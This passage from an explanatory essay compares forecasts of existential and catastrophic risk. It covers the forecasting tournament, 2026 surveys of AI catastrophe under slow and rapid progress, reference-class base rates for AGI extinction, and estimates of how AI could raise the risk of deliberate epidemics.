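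Even for a well-documented hazard such as natural pathogens, the historical rate can need a large adjustment. Williams reports that teams usually put the historical rate of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity at between 0.1% and 0.5% a year. Several teams calculated that the past rate implied a 20 to 24% chance by 2100. The median forecasts were much lower, at 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for experts, and most forecasters who explained the reduction cited modern medicine and other technology. The superforecasters' median is about a sixth of 22%, the midpoint of the teams' range, and the experts' is a little over a third. Both groups thought the danger had fallen, but they differed by about a factor of two over how much.

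Small changes in wording can matter more than any of this. In a separate survey, members of the American public first gave probabilities as percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction by AI. In a follow-up, respondents saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI. titotal sees this as evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The medians fell by similar factors, 750,000 for all causes and 600,000 for AI, so the problem seems to lie in estimating extinction in general. Experts and superforecasters might be less easily swayed, but the survey did not include them.

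### What the tournament could not settle

The participants had four months to change each other's minds, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much. Participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people search for evidence that supports their existing views when results are unlikely to embarrass them soon. This would also affect nuclear forecasts for 2100, though the worst disagreement was about AI.

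The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 short-range questions whose answers are now known. The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress. On average, the superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the progress that occurred on four AI tests, and the experts gave 24.6%. The superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

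This counts against the superforecasters on AI progress, but it does not show that the experts were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risk from AI or other causes. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen.

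More advanced AI would probably not bring the two groups' estimates together either. Hadshar reports a follow-up survey in which participants had to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The gap narrowed only from a factor of nine to a factor of six, so most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do once it existed.

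### Forecasts from 2026

Newer surveys have moved from a single estimate toward estimates that depend on how AI develops. In May and June 2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI-related catastrophe under different scenarios for AI progress, again defining catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

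| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The 10% for rapid progress is close to the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, and the 2% for slow progress is close to the superforecasters' 2.13%. This suggests that expectations about AI progress account for part of the old disagreement, but it does not show that anyone changed their mind, because different people answered. By 2030 it should be fairly clear which scenario was closer, but not whether five was the right multiplier.

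With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. Subtracting the 10% for AI leaves about 5% for everything else, including nuclear war and pandemics. But some of the experts thought AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. For example, if an AI system misread radar data and a nuclear war followed, the war could count as either a nuclear or an AI catastrophe. Estimates of nuclear risk and AI risk may therefore partly cover the same events.

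Other recent estimates are harder to compare. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) reports that 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. But a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which is a far lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked language models the same question that an earlier survey had asked 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models' closer agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, because the models probably learned from many of the same texts. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about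 people, who may settle on a published number when they have little evidence of their own.

### Base rates for AI

Some people think AI does have reference classes. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans, and uses them to estimate the chance that such AGI causes human extinction by 2070. The table lists the main classes relevant to extinction.

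| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everyone | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

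Different ways of combining the classes give estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The high estimates depend mainly on comparing AI with the arrival of humans, which drove many large animals to extinction. The low ones depend on treating AI as another suggested threat, like an asteroid or a supernova.

The estimate from earlier inventions works much like the nuclear estimates that start after 1945. No invention has caused human extinction, so the count is zero and the answer comes from a prior. With the prior that Freitas-Groff uses, n threatening inventions without an extinction give

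chance of extinction from the next one = 0.5 / (n + 1)

The estimate depends on how many past inventions someone considers threatening. A list of seven gives 6.3% and a list of 81 gives 0.6%, which match the two ends of the range in the table. Nuclear estimates that start in 1949 involve a similar choice, although it is easier to count years than to decide which inventions were threatening.

Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and says it required many subjective decisions, including how much weight to give each reference class. The usual objection is that each side can pick the classes that suit it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate requires. That is useful, but it does not overcome Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because the history of mammals or inventions does not show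 how similar AI will be to either. The resulting AI estimate is formally based on past frequencies, but it depends mostly on judging which past cases are relevant. That judgment changes the estimate far more than the choice of years or exposure did for nuclear war.

### AI forecasts inside pandemic estimates

An estimator who adjusts pandemic risk for present conditions also has to decide how much AI helps people who might release a pathogen. In the survey described earlier, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert estimated that the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants did not expect AI to match the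 team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, before the study came out. Anyone who accepted the experts' multiplier should therefore have used the higher figure from the time the study was published.

A laboratory trial then gave evidence in the other direction. Before Hong and colleagues published its results, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and superforecasters to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The median forecast was that 27% of the beginners with AI would complete the three core tasks, but only about 5% did. Virologists overestimated the most, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters the least, with 16%. After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters again estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine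 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The test result and the trial result are compatible, because answering hard questions about virology is different from enabling a beginner to do the work by hand. But anyone estimating the risk of an epidemic has to decide which result matters more. Participants told Parry and colleagues that if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, they would only roughly double their estimate of the yearly risk, to 0.7%. They evidently thought laboratory skill was one of several obstacles.

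Safeguards make the adjustment even more uncertain. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from evading safety filters and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. The multiplier is about four without these measures and 1.3 with them, so choosing one requires forecasting policy as well as technology.

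*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, reference classes and expert opinion to estimate the danger from a single attacker. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan attacks, the yearly risk of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. The report estimates the added harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The historical cases help estimate the starting rate, but no past attack shows how much AI would raise it.

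Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies less strongly to these forecasts than to forecasts of extinction. Trials can measure how much AI helps with laboratory work, and epidemics of the size being forecast have occurred many times, although none is known to have resulted from a deliberate attack. But leaving AI out of a pandemic estimate still involves a forecast about AI, because it assumes that AI will not change the risk of a deliberate or accidental release.
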